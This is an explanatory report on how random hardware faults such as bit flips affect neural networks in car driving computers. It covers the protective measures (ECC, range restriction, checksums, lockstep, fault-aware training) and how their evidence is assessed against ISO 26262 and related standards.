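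A manufacturer that sells a million cars can't practically train a separate network for each chip's error pattern. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) instead trains with random error patterns, keeps the weights within a narrow range and stores them in a format chosen to limit the damage from flips. With 4-bit weights and 1% of bits wrong, this could save 30% of the energy, and the error rate rose by less than 2.5%. If that means percentage points, as is usual in such tests, the network could give up to 25 more wrong answers per 1,000 images. The underlying measurements, which Stutz and colleagues also use, come from 32 memory arrays of only 4 kilobytes each.

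That may be a good trade in a battery-powered gadget, but it is hard to justify in a pedestrian detector. *BERRY* notes that low voltage also weakens ECC, because several cells in one word may fail together.

### Limiting oversized activations

Range restriction addresses the rare but enormous errors that bit flips in floating-point numbers cause. Engineers run the network on ordinary images, record the highest and lowest activations in each layer, and add a check for values outside those limits.

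*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) gives an example of how limiting a layer's output can reduce the effect of a fault. A pooling step should output 2, but a fault adds 1,024 and makes it 1,026. The next layer passes this value to many neurons, whose activation function has a limit of 1,000, so each outputs 1,000 instead of 2. The activation function before the pooling step has a limit of 10, and without a fault, pooling cannot produce a larger value than it receives. Applying the same limit to the pooling step therefore cuts 1,026 to 10 before it spreads. Each neuron is then off by 8 instead of 998, an error the rest of the network can usually tolerate.

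Their method, Ranger, adds such limits throughout the network. In one test with a steering network, a fault changed the output from 156.58 degrees to −46.47, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91. Across eight networks, it made harmful errors about 3 to 50 times rarer:

| Network | Harmful flips without Ranger | Harmful flips with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers, average | 14.92% | 0.44% |
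| Comma.ai steering model | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| NVIDIA Dave steering model | 20.42% | 7.35% |

Ranger increased computation by only 0.53% on average and did not reduce accuracy in fault-free runs. It helped the Dave model least because the function that calculates that model's steering angle turns small input errors into large output errors. The tests assumed that ECC protected the memory and that control logic never failed. They also left out faults in the last layer, where clipping does not help because the values are already the network's scores. Chen and colleagues suggest duplicating that layer, which accounts for a tiny share of the network's values.

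A range check can also raise an alarm instead of changing the value. The detector that Li and colleagues tested allows a 10% margin beyond the normal range, and it caught 92.5% of the faults that changed the answer (its recall). They report a precision of 90.2%, but they define precision by comparing the harmless faults that triggered the detector with all injected faults, rather than as the usual share of alarms that are justified. The figure probably means that 9.8% of injected faults caused needless alarms. Since only about 1% of faults changed the answer, most alarms would follow harmless faults.

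Real faults are so rare that braking for each one would cause little disruption. False alarms are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues found that 5 of 50,000 normal test images produced values beyond the limits in one network. At 30 frames a second, that rate would mean a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. Braking each time would do harm, whereas clipping the values does almost none.

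The check's effectiveness also depends on what it does with an oversized value. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) compared clipping the value with setting it to zero. Zeroing worked much better for flipped weights, reducing wrong answers to about 1% or less in three image classifiers. A flipped weight can distort the whole grid of activations that a filter produces. Clipping then leaves much of the grid at the maximum allowed value, as if the filter had found its feature everywhere, while zeroing largely switches the filter off.

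The team also tested a network that classifies road users in traffic-camera images. When bits flipped in its weights, its most common dangerous mistake was labelling a pedestrian as a car, and zeroing prevented over 99% of these mistakes. When bits flipped in its activations, it often labelled a pedestrian as background, and zeroing prevented over 91% of its most common dangerous mistakes.

### Wrong values that look normal

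A range check can't catch a wrong value that is within the normal range. If a layer's activations normally lie between 0 and 40, a flip that changes 35 to 3 passes the check, although it may erase the outline of a cyclist. The gate-level simulations of a graphics processor showed that many hardware faults produce zeros, and zero is a normal value in almost every layer.

The check adds even less to networks that use 8-bit integers. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work for them too, but did not test it. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) tested it against deliberately chosen flips and found no benefit in any of six image networks. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's limits were the same as those of the number format. Such a network already clips every oversized result, which helps to explain its tolerance of random flips,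 but the remaining errors all fall within the normal range.

### Training with injected faults

Engineers can also flip random bits while they train a network, so that it learns to rely less on any single value. This adds no computation when the finished network runs. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues tested the method on two small image classifiers with 8-bit weights and activations in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025). With this training, one network could withstand about 1.5 times as many flips per image before losing one point of accuracy, and the other three times as many. Accuracy without faults stayed the same.

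The team had to leave out the 32-bit running totals because flips there caused errors large enough to destabilise training. It assumed that hardware protected those totals and the control logic, which are among the most vulnerable parts of an AI accelerator. The benefit is also greatest when many bits flip at once, as they do at low voltage, whereas in a car, flips in the accelerator's memory should be years apart.

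For permanent faults, training can account for the values that damaged memory cells can still store. Suppose a weight should be 5, or 0101 in binary, but the bit worth 4 is stuck at 0. Storing 0101 would produce 0001, or 1, which is an error of 4. The nearest value the cells can hold is 3, or 0011, which reduces the error to 2. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) combines this choice with special training and reports that image networks with 4-bit weights tolerated faults in up to 20% of their bits. However, this method requires mapping the faults in each chip.

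Retraining also produces a new network, so a car maker has to repeat its safety tests.

### A second network as supervisor

A supervising network can check for wrong answers without any change to the main network. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) train a small network to examine the scores an image classifier gives to all its categories. In one example, a flipped weight made a classifier read a handwritten 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the score for 6 is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest. Such an unusual combination can reveal an error even if every score is within its normal range.

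The team tested supervisors for five classifiers. The supervisors added 0.3% to 1.1% to the number of parameters and caught 91% to 95% of the wrong answers that single bit flips caused. They also raised false alarms for 2.6% to 12% of correct answers, which would be roughly one to four false alarms a second at 30 frames a second. As with the activation monitor that Rahaman and colleagues built, nearly all alarms in a car would be false.

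Cano-Páez and colleagues recommend responding to an alarm by reloading the weights and running the network again. A car could not do this several times a second, so it would need a stricter threshold for raising an alarm, which would miss more errors. The supervisor takes category scores as input, so a network that outputs a distance or steering angle would need a different design.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

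Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, and a checksum can test the result without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a layer multiplies these two matrices:

| Inputs A | Weights B | Correct product C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The rows of C should add up to the same numbers, and they do, since 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.

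Suppose a bit flip turns 22 into 30. The first row of C then adds up to 49, which is 8 too many. To find the wrong number, the hardware can use a second checksum that multiplies each entry by its column number and adds the results, as *V-ABFT* (2026) describes. For the first row, this checksum should be 1 × 19 + 2 × 22 = 63, but it is 1 × 19 + 2 × 30 = 79. The difference is 16, and 16 ÷ 8 = 2, so the error is in column 2. Subtracting 8 from that entry restores 22.

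The check takes a smaller share of the computation as the matrices grow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while a basic check takes a few million operations. In practice the computer also has to move the data, and *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites an average increase of 8.89% in running time for one version on a graphics processor.

Two errors in the same row can cancel out, for example if one number is 8 too high and another is 8 too low. The correction also works only if each row has at most one error, but a neutron can corrupt a whole block of results in a graphics processor. In that case the checksum usually still detects the problem, but the computer has to repeat the multiplication.

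Rounding also complicates checks on floating-point numbers. The two ways of calculating a checksum give slightly different results even on perfect hardware, so the check has to allow some difference, and small errors can go undetected. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) set the tolerance for BF16 so that fault-free hardware would cause one false alarm in a million multiplications. The check caught 304 of 400 exponent flips (76%), short of Khosla's 90% target, and none of 600 flips in the lowest fraction bits. The missed exponent flips might matter, though flips in the low bits rarely do. Even this tolerance could be too strict for a car, because a network with 50 matrix multiplications per frame would cause a false alarm about every 11 minutes.

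Real defects may be harder to catch than simulated ones. Khosla cites a test by other researchers in which a checksum missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty servers, apparently because the errors were small enough to pass as rounding.

With integers, the sums match exactly unless something is wrong, so an accelerator like Tesla's needs no tolerance to avoid false alarms. It might still repeat many calculations needlessly, because the network would have masked most of the errors. *ReaLM* (2025) therefore starts a recovery only when the size and frequency of errors suggest that they will affect the result. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small network to predict which images and layers are most vulnerable, and relaxes the checks for the others. This reduced the computing overhead by an average of 42% compared with a fixed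 choice of layers. The predictions were right in more than 95% of cases, but a wrong one could leave a vulnerable image with weak protection.

### Why two copies can agree on a wrong answer

Running the network twice and comparing the results detects most soft errors in the calculation, because a particle is very unlikely to cause the same error both times. This doubles the computing time but needs no second chip. The comparison is simplest when correct runs give identical results. Khosla found identical results in all 44 test calculations on one graphics processor, but warns against assuming the same of other hardware.

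Lockstep runs two copies of a processor side by side and compares them at every step, so it can detect an error almost immediately, but it at least doubles the processor's area. Designers often run one copy slightly behind the other so that a voltage dip affects them at different points in the program. Comparing two copies doesn't reveal which one is wrong. With three copies, a majority vote can correct the error, but the hardware and power consumption roughly triple, and the voting circuit also needs protection.

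All these comparisons miss an error that affects both copies in the same way. Suppose a weight should be 0.5, but a flip in shared memory has changed it to −0.5. For an input of 4, both processors calculate −2 instead of 2, so their results match. A checksum of the weights can catch the error only if the computer calculated it before the flip.

A defect in the hardware can have the same effect. Running the calculation twice on Facebook's faulty core would have produced zero both times. A second core would probably have exposed the fault, unless both cores shared a design error.

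Separate copies of the weights help, unless both come from the same corrupted file. Processors of different designs are less likely to share a defect, but they may round numbers differently, so the comparison again needs a tolerance.

### Hardening the most sensitive latches

Latches are small circuits that hold a bit between steps of a calculation, much as flip-flops do. Designers can make them harder to flip, at a price in area. Li and colleagues compare three designs:

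| Latch design | Reduction in failures | Area compared with an ordinary latch |
|---|---|---|
| Strike suppression | 6.3 times | 1.15 times |
| Redundant node | 37 times | 2 times |
| Three copies | 1,000,000 times | 3.5 times |

Flips in a few high bits cause most of the harm, so the team matched each latch's design to the sensitivity of its bit. This combination of designs reduced latch failures by a factor of 100 for about 20% more latch area, whereas using the strongest design everywhere would add 250%. As a hypothetical illustration, using the strongest design for only 8% of the latches would add the same 20%, and it would achieve the hundredfold reduction if those latches caused 99% of the failures.

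The 20% refers to the latches alone, not the whole chip. In Arm's Ethos-U55, a mix of hardening and duplication needed at least 38% more area to meet the strictest limit. Hardening also doesn't protect memory cells or guard against permanent faults in the arithmetic circuits. Which latches to harden depends on the number format and the network, but the chip may stay in the car for 15 years and run many versions of the software.

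### What happens after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the car can respond before the error becomes dangerous. The quickest response is to repeat the calculation, which works for soft errors that have disappeared. Chen and colleagues assume that a car has 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and cite an object detector that needs 25.5. The remaining 7.5 milliseconds are too few for a second full run. The computer could repeat only the layer that failed its check, or skip the frame and rely on object tracking until the next one.

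If the weights are wrong, the computer has to reload them from an intact copy. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) disturbed a small accelerator with electromagnetic pulses, and reloading the network restored its accuracy in every case observed. The paper suggests comparing all the scores, instead of just the top category, in regular tests on reference images. This can catch more errors, but small losses of accuracy can still look like normal variation.

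The time between checks adds to the delay. In openpilot, the fastest steering faults caused a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average. If the computer checked every half second and took 0.05 seconds to read 50 megabytes of weights at 1 gigabyte a second, about 0.75 seconds would remain in the worst case to correct the car's course. Reloading the weights will not help if the memory cell is stuck, so a second alarm soon after the first should lead to a different response.

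The car can then switch to a backup computer. The backup has to be running already, because the car would travel too far while the backup started up. The backup also needs up-to-date information about surrounding vehicles. If it copies this from the main computer, it may copy the error too, so it is safer for the backup to process the sensor data itself.

When no reliable computer is left for normal driving, the car has to stop. Geissler and colleagues list an emergency stop among the possible responses when a network produces infinity or "not a number". From 120 kilometres an hour, braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 4 seconds and 69 metres. A gentler stop at 3 metres per second squared takes 11 seconds and 185 metres. The car still has to be steered until it stops, so the stopping system can't depend on the part that failed. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, so a single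 alarm from a detector that is often wrong should not trigger it.

The table compares the measures.

| Measure | What it catches | Benefit | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | An odd number of flips in a group | Detection only | One bit per group | Cannot restore modified data |
| SECDED | One or two flips per word | Corrects one, detects two | 12.5% more memory | Three flips can look like one |
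| Interleaving | Neighbouring flips from one strike | Spreads them over several words | Different memory layout, no extra check bits | Faults in shared circuits |
| Scrubbing | Single flips before a second arrives | Stops flips from accumulating | Regular memory reads | Cannot repair stuck cells |
| RangeGuard | Values that change range | Handles up to 64 wrong bits per 32-byte block | Uses existing check bits | Gives only approximate values |
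| Range restriction | Oversized activations | 3 to 50 times fewer harmful errors | About 0.5% more computation | Misses wrong values within the range |
| Fault-aware training | Random flips in weights and activations | Tolerates 1.5 to 3 times as many flips | Retraining and new safety tests | Large errors in running totals, control faults |
| Supervising network | Unusual combinations of scores | Catches 91% to 95% of wrong answers | About 1% more parameters | Frequent false alarms |
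| Checksums | Errors in matrix multiplication | Exact for integers, caught 76% of BF16 exponent flips | About 9% more time in one version | Weights that are already wrong |
| Running twice | Soft errors in the calculation | Detects differences between runs | Twice the computing time | Permanent faults and wrong weights |
| Lockstep | Faults in one of two processors | Detects errors almost immediately | At least twice the processor area | Mistakes that both copies share |
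| Selective latch hardening | Flips in latches | 100 times fewer latch failures | About 20% more latch area | Memory errors and permanent faults |

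## How the evidence is assessed against car safety standards

Engineers need a limit against which to judge how often a network's output goes wrong. ISO 26262 provides limits that depend on the hazard rather than the chip, since a wrong output from the same processor might be a nuisance in a parking display but fatal in automatic braking.

### From a hazard to an ASIL

The car maker starts with a hazard, such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian, and rates it on three scales. Severity runs from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries the victim may not survive. Exposure runs from E1 for very rare driving situations to E4 for situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

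The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding the three digits gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. Suppose missing a pedestrian in town rates S3 and E4. If nearly all drivers would notice and brake in time, the third rating might be C2, which makes the total 9 and the level ASIL C. In a car without a driver, the same failure would be rated C3, which makes the level ASIL D, even with the same chip and network.

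The car maker then turns each hazard into a safety goal. *Functional Safety Verification For ISO 26262*, by Rich, Mahatme and Nitzan, gives the example that a car must not activate its emergency brake unintentionally. A chip maker usually doesn't know its customers' safety goals, so it designs the chip for an imagined system and publishes its "assumptions of use". The car maker has to check that the real system meets them.

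### Three hardware metrics

The single-point fault metric measures how much of the hardware's fault rate is harmless or under control:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of faults that can violate the safety goal on their own) ÷ (rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware)

The latent-fault metric covers faults that do no harm alone but stay hidden until a second fault occurs. A broken ECC circuit, for example, goes unnoticed until a bit flips and the circuit fails to correct it. The metric is the share of the remaining faults that do not stay hidden. The third metric, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), is the average rate at which such failures violate the safety goal.

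| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | under 100 FIT | under 100 FIT | under 10 FIT |

Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU* gives these values for the 2018 edition. The hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2018) only recommends meeting the targets for ASIL B but requires it for ASIL C and D. Instead of calculating the PMHF, a manufacturer may examine each possible cause of a violation separately.

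The 10 FIT limit applies to all the hardware behind a safety goal, including sensors, power supply and brakes. Li and colleagues applied it to the chip alone, which is generous. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives an example in which a control unit uses 3 FIT, leaving 7 for everything else. To check the total, engineers combine the parts' failure rates in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to a violation of the safety goal. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends this or a similar calculation for automated cars.

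According to ISO, a safety mechanism can count towards the metrics only if it can control a fault within the time the system tolerates. Checking the weights every five seconds would therefore not count for the fastest steering faults in the openpilot simulations, which caused a hazard much sooner. The rule for latent faults is looser. For ASIL C and D, testing the ECC circuit once per drive can be enough.

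The second edition of ISO 26262, from December 2018, is still current, and the thresholds in the table apply until the third edition replaces it. ISO started a 12-week ballot on a draft of the new hardware part on 14 October 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would appear in 2027 at the earliest and include updates for AI.

### A fault budget for one cache

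An 8-megabyte cache holds 64 megabits. At an illustrative 100 FIT per megabit, it suffers 6,400 FIT of bit flips. Suppose 0.3% of them change the network's output, which is within the range that software fault injection has found:

6,400 FIT × 0.003 = 19 FIT

A rate of 19 FIT, or 19 wrong outputs per billion hours, is nearly twice the ASIL D limit for the whole system. If a million cars are each driven 400 hours a year, a total of 400 million hours, that rate means about eight wrong outputs a year.

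If the cache has ECC that leaves 1% of the faults uncorrected, the rate falls from 6,400 FIT to 64, and 0.3% of that is 0.19 FIT, or one wrong output in the fleet about every 13 years.

This last step assumes that the faults ECC leaves uncorrected change the output no more often than other faults. But ECC corrects single flips and leaves multiple ones, which may well be more harmful. If 16% of these uncorrected faults changed the output, the cache alone would reach 10 FIT. ECC would detect many of them, but the car would still need a safe way to respond.

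The figure of 100 FIT per megabit is probably too high for a modern chip. AMD measured 15 and 2.0 FIT per megabit in two types of on-chip memory in its 7-nanometre generation, each with an uncertainty of 50%. At 15 FIT per megabit and without ECC, the cache would have 960 FIT of bit flips and 2.9 FIT of wrong outputs. With ECC, even if every surviving fault changed the output, wrong outputs would total 9.6 FIT, just under the limit.

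These are memories in programmable chips, and a processor's cache may differ. The rate also does not fall steadily with each generation. *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER* (Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) found fewer soft errors per bit at 3 nanometres than at 5, although the rate had risen from 7 to 5. At 3 nanometres, the rate increased exponentially as the supply voltage fell, so a chip run at a lower voltage to save power could have a much higher rate.

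The rates also depend on location. AMD states its rates for New York City, but neutrons are nearly four times as numerous in Denver, which is about 1,600 metres above sea level.

| Assumptions | Flips in the cache | Wrong outputs without ECC | Per year in a million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 FIT per megabit, 0.3% change the output | 6,400 FIT | 19 FIT | 7.7 |
| 15 FIT per megabit | 960 FIT | 2.9 FIT | 1.2 |
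| 2.0 FIT per megabit | 128 FIT | 0.4 FIT | 0.15 |
| 15 FIT per megabit, 1.62% change the output | 960 FIT | 16 FIT | 6.2 |
| 15 FIT per megabit, 32 megabytes instead of 8 | 3,840 FIT | 12 FIT | 4.6 |
| 15 FIT per megabit, all cars in Denver | about 3,600 FIT | 11 FIT | 4.4 |

The 1.62% is the highest propagation probability in the 2025 review by Li and colleagues. Any one of the last three changes pushes the unprotected cache over the limit again. Even the 2.9 FIT in the second row would use nearly all of the 3 FIT in the control unit example. The budget also leaves out the processor's logic, the main memory and all permanent faults.

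The budget is too strict in one respect, because it counts every changed output as dangerous. In the beam tests of Google's Coral chip, fewer than 5% of the silent corruptions in the worse of two object detectors were critical. If that share applied here, only 0.14 of the 2.9 FIT of wrong outputs would be critical.

### Who may take credit for masking

The 0.3% in the budget results from masking, which can make an unprotected memory look well protected. If only 0.3% of the cache's faults are dangerous, its single-point fault metric is 99.7%. That meets the 99% threshold for ASIL D, although the cache has no protection and, at 100 FIT per megabit, exceeds the PMHF limit. If the assessment doesn't count masked faults as safe, the metric is zero.

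Texas Instruments' *Special Considerations for Transient Faults* (2020) explains that ISO 26262 does not allow engineers to reduce the base failure rate to account for masking or error correction. The cache's rate therefore stays at 6,400 FIT, and engineers separate safe faults from dangerous ones in a later step. By default, Texas Instruments treats half of the transient faults in on-chip memory and logic as safe, and none of the permanent faults. With that default, the unprotected cache would have 3,200 FIT of dangerous faults and a single-point fault metric of 50%, far too low even for ASIL B.

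AMD assumes that a larger share of flips are harmless in its chips' configuration memory, where it expects at most 10% to cause a malfunction. It can say this without knowing the customer's program because much of the wiring is unused in any design. A chip maker has no similar basis for claiming that a customer's neural network will mask 99.7% of flips.

The car maker, or the supplier that builds the complete driving computer, can test the real network on the real chip. ISO's semiconductor guidelines (2018) allow a system-level analysis to account for failure masking "when a justification is possible". They are not binding and do not specify what would justify a figure such as 99.7%. Software fault injection alone would be a weak justification because it does not cover the control logic.

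ISO also gives an example of an assumption failing. A chip's ECC corrects single errors and reports them to the processor, and the safety analysis assumes that software responds to the reports, but the system's developers leave that software out to save computing time. A chip's safety certificate does not prevent such mistakes, and Design & Reuse's *Fundamentals of Semiconductor ISO 26262 Certification* stresses that companies using a certified part must still analyse it for their own system.

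The chip maker and the car maker can also count the same masking twice. Suppose the chip maker classes half of the flips as safe because programs never read many of the affected values. The car maker then measures that 0.3% of all flips change the output. That measurement already includes flips in values that are never read, so multiplying 0.3% by one half would wrongly halve the failure rate.

### Why retraining can void the number

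For an ordinary processor, engineers calculate a vulnerability factor by determining whether a flip in each bit, at each moment, would cause an error. *Thales* (2022) adapts this to neural networks by replacing the yes-or-no answer with the network's accuracy under each fault, then averaging those accuracies, weighted by each fault's probability. The result depends on the trained weights and the test images as well as the chip, so retraining the network changes it even when the hardware stays the same.

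Geissler and colleagues provide an example. They tested the image classifier ResNet-50 on everyday photographs, and a retrained version on traffic-camera images:

| | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Highest normal activation in any layer | about 45 | about 19 |
| Wrong answers after one flip in a weight | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Wrong answers after one flip in an activation | 4.7% | 2.8% |

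The flips were all in sign and exponent bits, which makes the rates about four times as high as for flips in random bits. The retrained network did better, but the images were also different, and another round of training could make it do worse. In the budget with 15 FIT per megabit, the unprotected cache reaches 10 FIT if the propagation probability is about 1% instead of 0.3%.

Retraining can also make the limits for range restriction wrong. Keeping limits of 19 for a network whose activations normally reach 45 would distort correct results, while keeping limits of 45 for one whose activations never exceed 19 would let more errors through.

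A car maker therefore has to repeat at least some of the tests after each update. If the true rate of wrong outputs were 0.3%, a software test with 3,000 random flips would produce about nine. That result would put the rate between roughly 0.14% and 0.57% with 95% confidence, enough to rule out a rise to 1%. Tests of the chip's internal circuits are much more expensive. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) says that testing every possible fault in a complex car chip is prohibitively expensive, and proposes a learning program that chooses which fault to inject next.

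### A published safety case for range restriction

In 2021, Geissler and colleagues published a prototype safety case for image classifiers that use range restriction to limit oversized activations. Its main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors. They express the risk as a sum over all types of fault:

risk = Σ (chance of the fault) × [(1 − chance of detection) + (1 − chance of mitigation)] × severity

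The bracketed part of the formula counts an error twice if the system neither detects nor mitigates it, so the formula overstates the risk. Three supporting claims cover detection, mitigation and severity.

**The system detects critical soft errors.** The team injected single random bit flips into ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, all with FP32 numbers. When a flip caused a wrong answer, activations went out of range in about 99% or more of cases. But the paper defines its chance of detection as the share of out-of-range alarms that accompany a wrong answer or a value such as infinity, which measures how rare false alarms are, not how many errors the check misses. The claim still holds for these tests because the check missed very few errors.

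**The system mitigates soft errors.** The evidence for this claim is strong for some versions of the check but weak for clipping. With ten flips in the sign and exponent bits of the weights, the unprotected networks misclassified 50% to 65% of images. Clipping reduced this to 2.3% in ResNet-50, but VGG-16 and AlexNet were still wrong more than half the time. Zeroing and Backflip each reduced it to 1.2% or less in all three networks. Backflip resets an oversized value to 0, 2 or the layer's upper limit, depending on its size.

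**Range restriction does not make the remaining errors more severe.** In a test on the traffic-camera network, a mistake counted as dangerous if the network classified an object as something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian as a car or a car as background. Without protection, 41% of the wrong answers caused by a single weight flip were dangerous, as were 78% of those caused by a single activation flip. With range restriction, the dangerous share was similar or lower.

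If the network mistakes empty road for a pedestrian, the car could brake hard in front of a lorry, which Rich and colleagues' example of a safety goal forbids. The team leaves this danger out of its severity claim, treating such mistakes as harmless because they make the car more cautious.

The safety case also depends on a fallback. When the network produces infinity or "not a number", the system has to rerun the network or switch to another system. Rerunning it does not help if the cause is a flipped weight in memory. With ten flipped weights, VGG-16 produced such values for 22% of images and AlexNet for 26%, and range restriction did not reduce those rates.

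The safety case also assumes that the injected flips represent real soft errors. In the beam tests of graphics processors, one neutron often corrupted a whole block of results, and realistic fault patterns did far more harm than single flips. Another assumption is that numbers have eight exponent bits, as in FP32 and BF16. Range restriction did not help in tests of deliberately chosen flips in 8-bit integer networks, so the argument can't simply be applied to an integer accelerator like Tesla's.

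The biggest gap may be the treatment of time, because a flipped weight stays wrong for many frames. The formula requires the chance of a fault, which the user of the safety case must supply. Suppose the 8-megabyte cache holds only ResNet-50 weights and suffers 960 FIT of flips. In the tests, a random weight flip spoiled 1.8% of images on average, which would give 17 FIT of harmful faults. But nearly all the wrong answers came from flips in the top exponent bit, one of the 32 bits in each weight, and those flips spoiled more than half of the images on average. Over many frames, most flips in that bit would eventually spoil at least one, so the rate of harmful faults is closer to 960 ÷ 32, or 30 FIT.

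Zeroing reduces the share of spoiled images to almost nothing, but the average does not show how the remaining errors are distributed. If each flip in the top exponent bit still spoiled one frame in 10,000, a car with one such flip would have about 11 bad frames an hour until it reloaded the weights. A car's safety case therefore needs to show how many faults can ever cause a dangerous decision and how long each one lasts.

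### Missing a pedestrian on perfect hardware

A network can fail to detect a pedestrian even when the chip computes every bit correctly, perhaps because its training images included few people in dark clothing at night, or none carrying a large box that hides their outline. ECC has no bit errors to correct, and two processors in lockstep produce the same wrong output, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. The network will make the same mistake whenever it is given the same image.

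ISO 26262 does not cover this problem because it deals with malfunctions and excludes nominal performance. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, fills much of the gap. It applies to systems that must use sensors and algorithms to interpret their surroundings, and covers the hazards that arise when these systems work as designed but not well enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. It covers the risk from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI (ISO, 2024). It applies even where ISO 21448 does not, for example to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It also covers choosing training data, monitoring cars on the road, and retesting and reapproving a retrained network.

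The ISO document does not set a maximum error rate for pedestrian detection. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and is changing too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements. Each manufacturer has to build its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This gives car makers flexibility but makes two companies' safety claims hard to compare.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that standards traditionally set no failure rate for software because software fails systematically, not at random. The paper still recommends numerical targets for learned components, since their errors also contribute to the overall failure rate. Where the target is lenient, it recommends that manufacturers show they have also removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable.

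AI models make errors on fault-free hardware far more often than hardware faults occur. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) puts the error rate of the best image classifiers on a standard test at about 1%, even when they are allowed five guesses per image. At 30 frames a second, that would be 1,080 errors an hour. If only one in a million were dangerous, that would still be about a million FIT, while the limit for hardware is 10 FIT. The comparison is very rough, since successive frames are similar and the test has little to do with driving. As the paper notes, many errors are harmless and other systems in the car could catch some.

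The two kinds of error also interact. If a network is barely confident enough to report a pedestrian, a small hardware error can make it miss the pedestrian. Fault tests often leave out difficult images. Geissler and colleagues, for instance, used only traffic images that their network classified correctly without faults. A car maker should also test images that the network only just gets right, because average results may hide a higher propagation probability in darkness or rain.

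### What the makers claim

Manufacturers describe their protective hardware and compliance with standards, but they rarely give a failure rate for a complete driving system. Tesla's designers cite redundant chips and power supplies, while NVIDIA cites Orin's ASIL B design and lockstep cores, and Thor's safety microcontroller. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2025) presents Halos, the company's wider safety system, as a combination of hardware, software, tools and AI models, but that description doesn't include how often the system fails.

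Infineon says that its AURIX TC3xx microcontrollers comply with ISO 26262:2018 and that it also assessed them against IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. Such microcontrollers typically run conventional control software. Their compliance is not evidence of how well a neural network on another chip detects pedestrians.

An ASIL B chip can still be part of an ASIL D system. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each of which then needs to meet only ASIL B, but the 10 FIT limit still applies to the system as a whole. Suppose each of two chips has a dangerous failure rate of 100 FIT, and the car can stop safely if either one fails. Independent failures would almost never hit both chips in the same hour. But if 10% of the failures came from a shared cause, such as the power supply or a corrupted file of weights,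 those alone would total 10 FIT.
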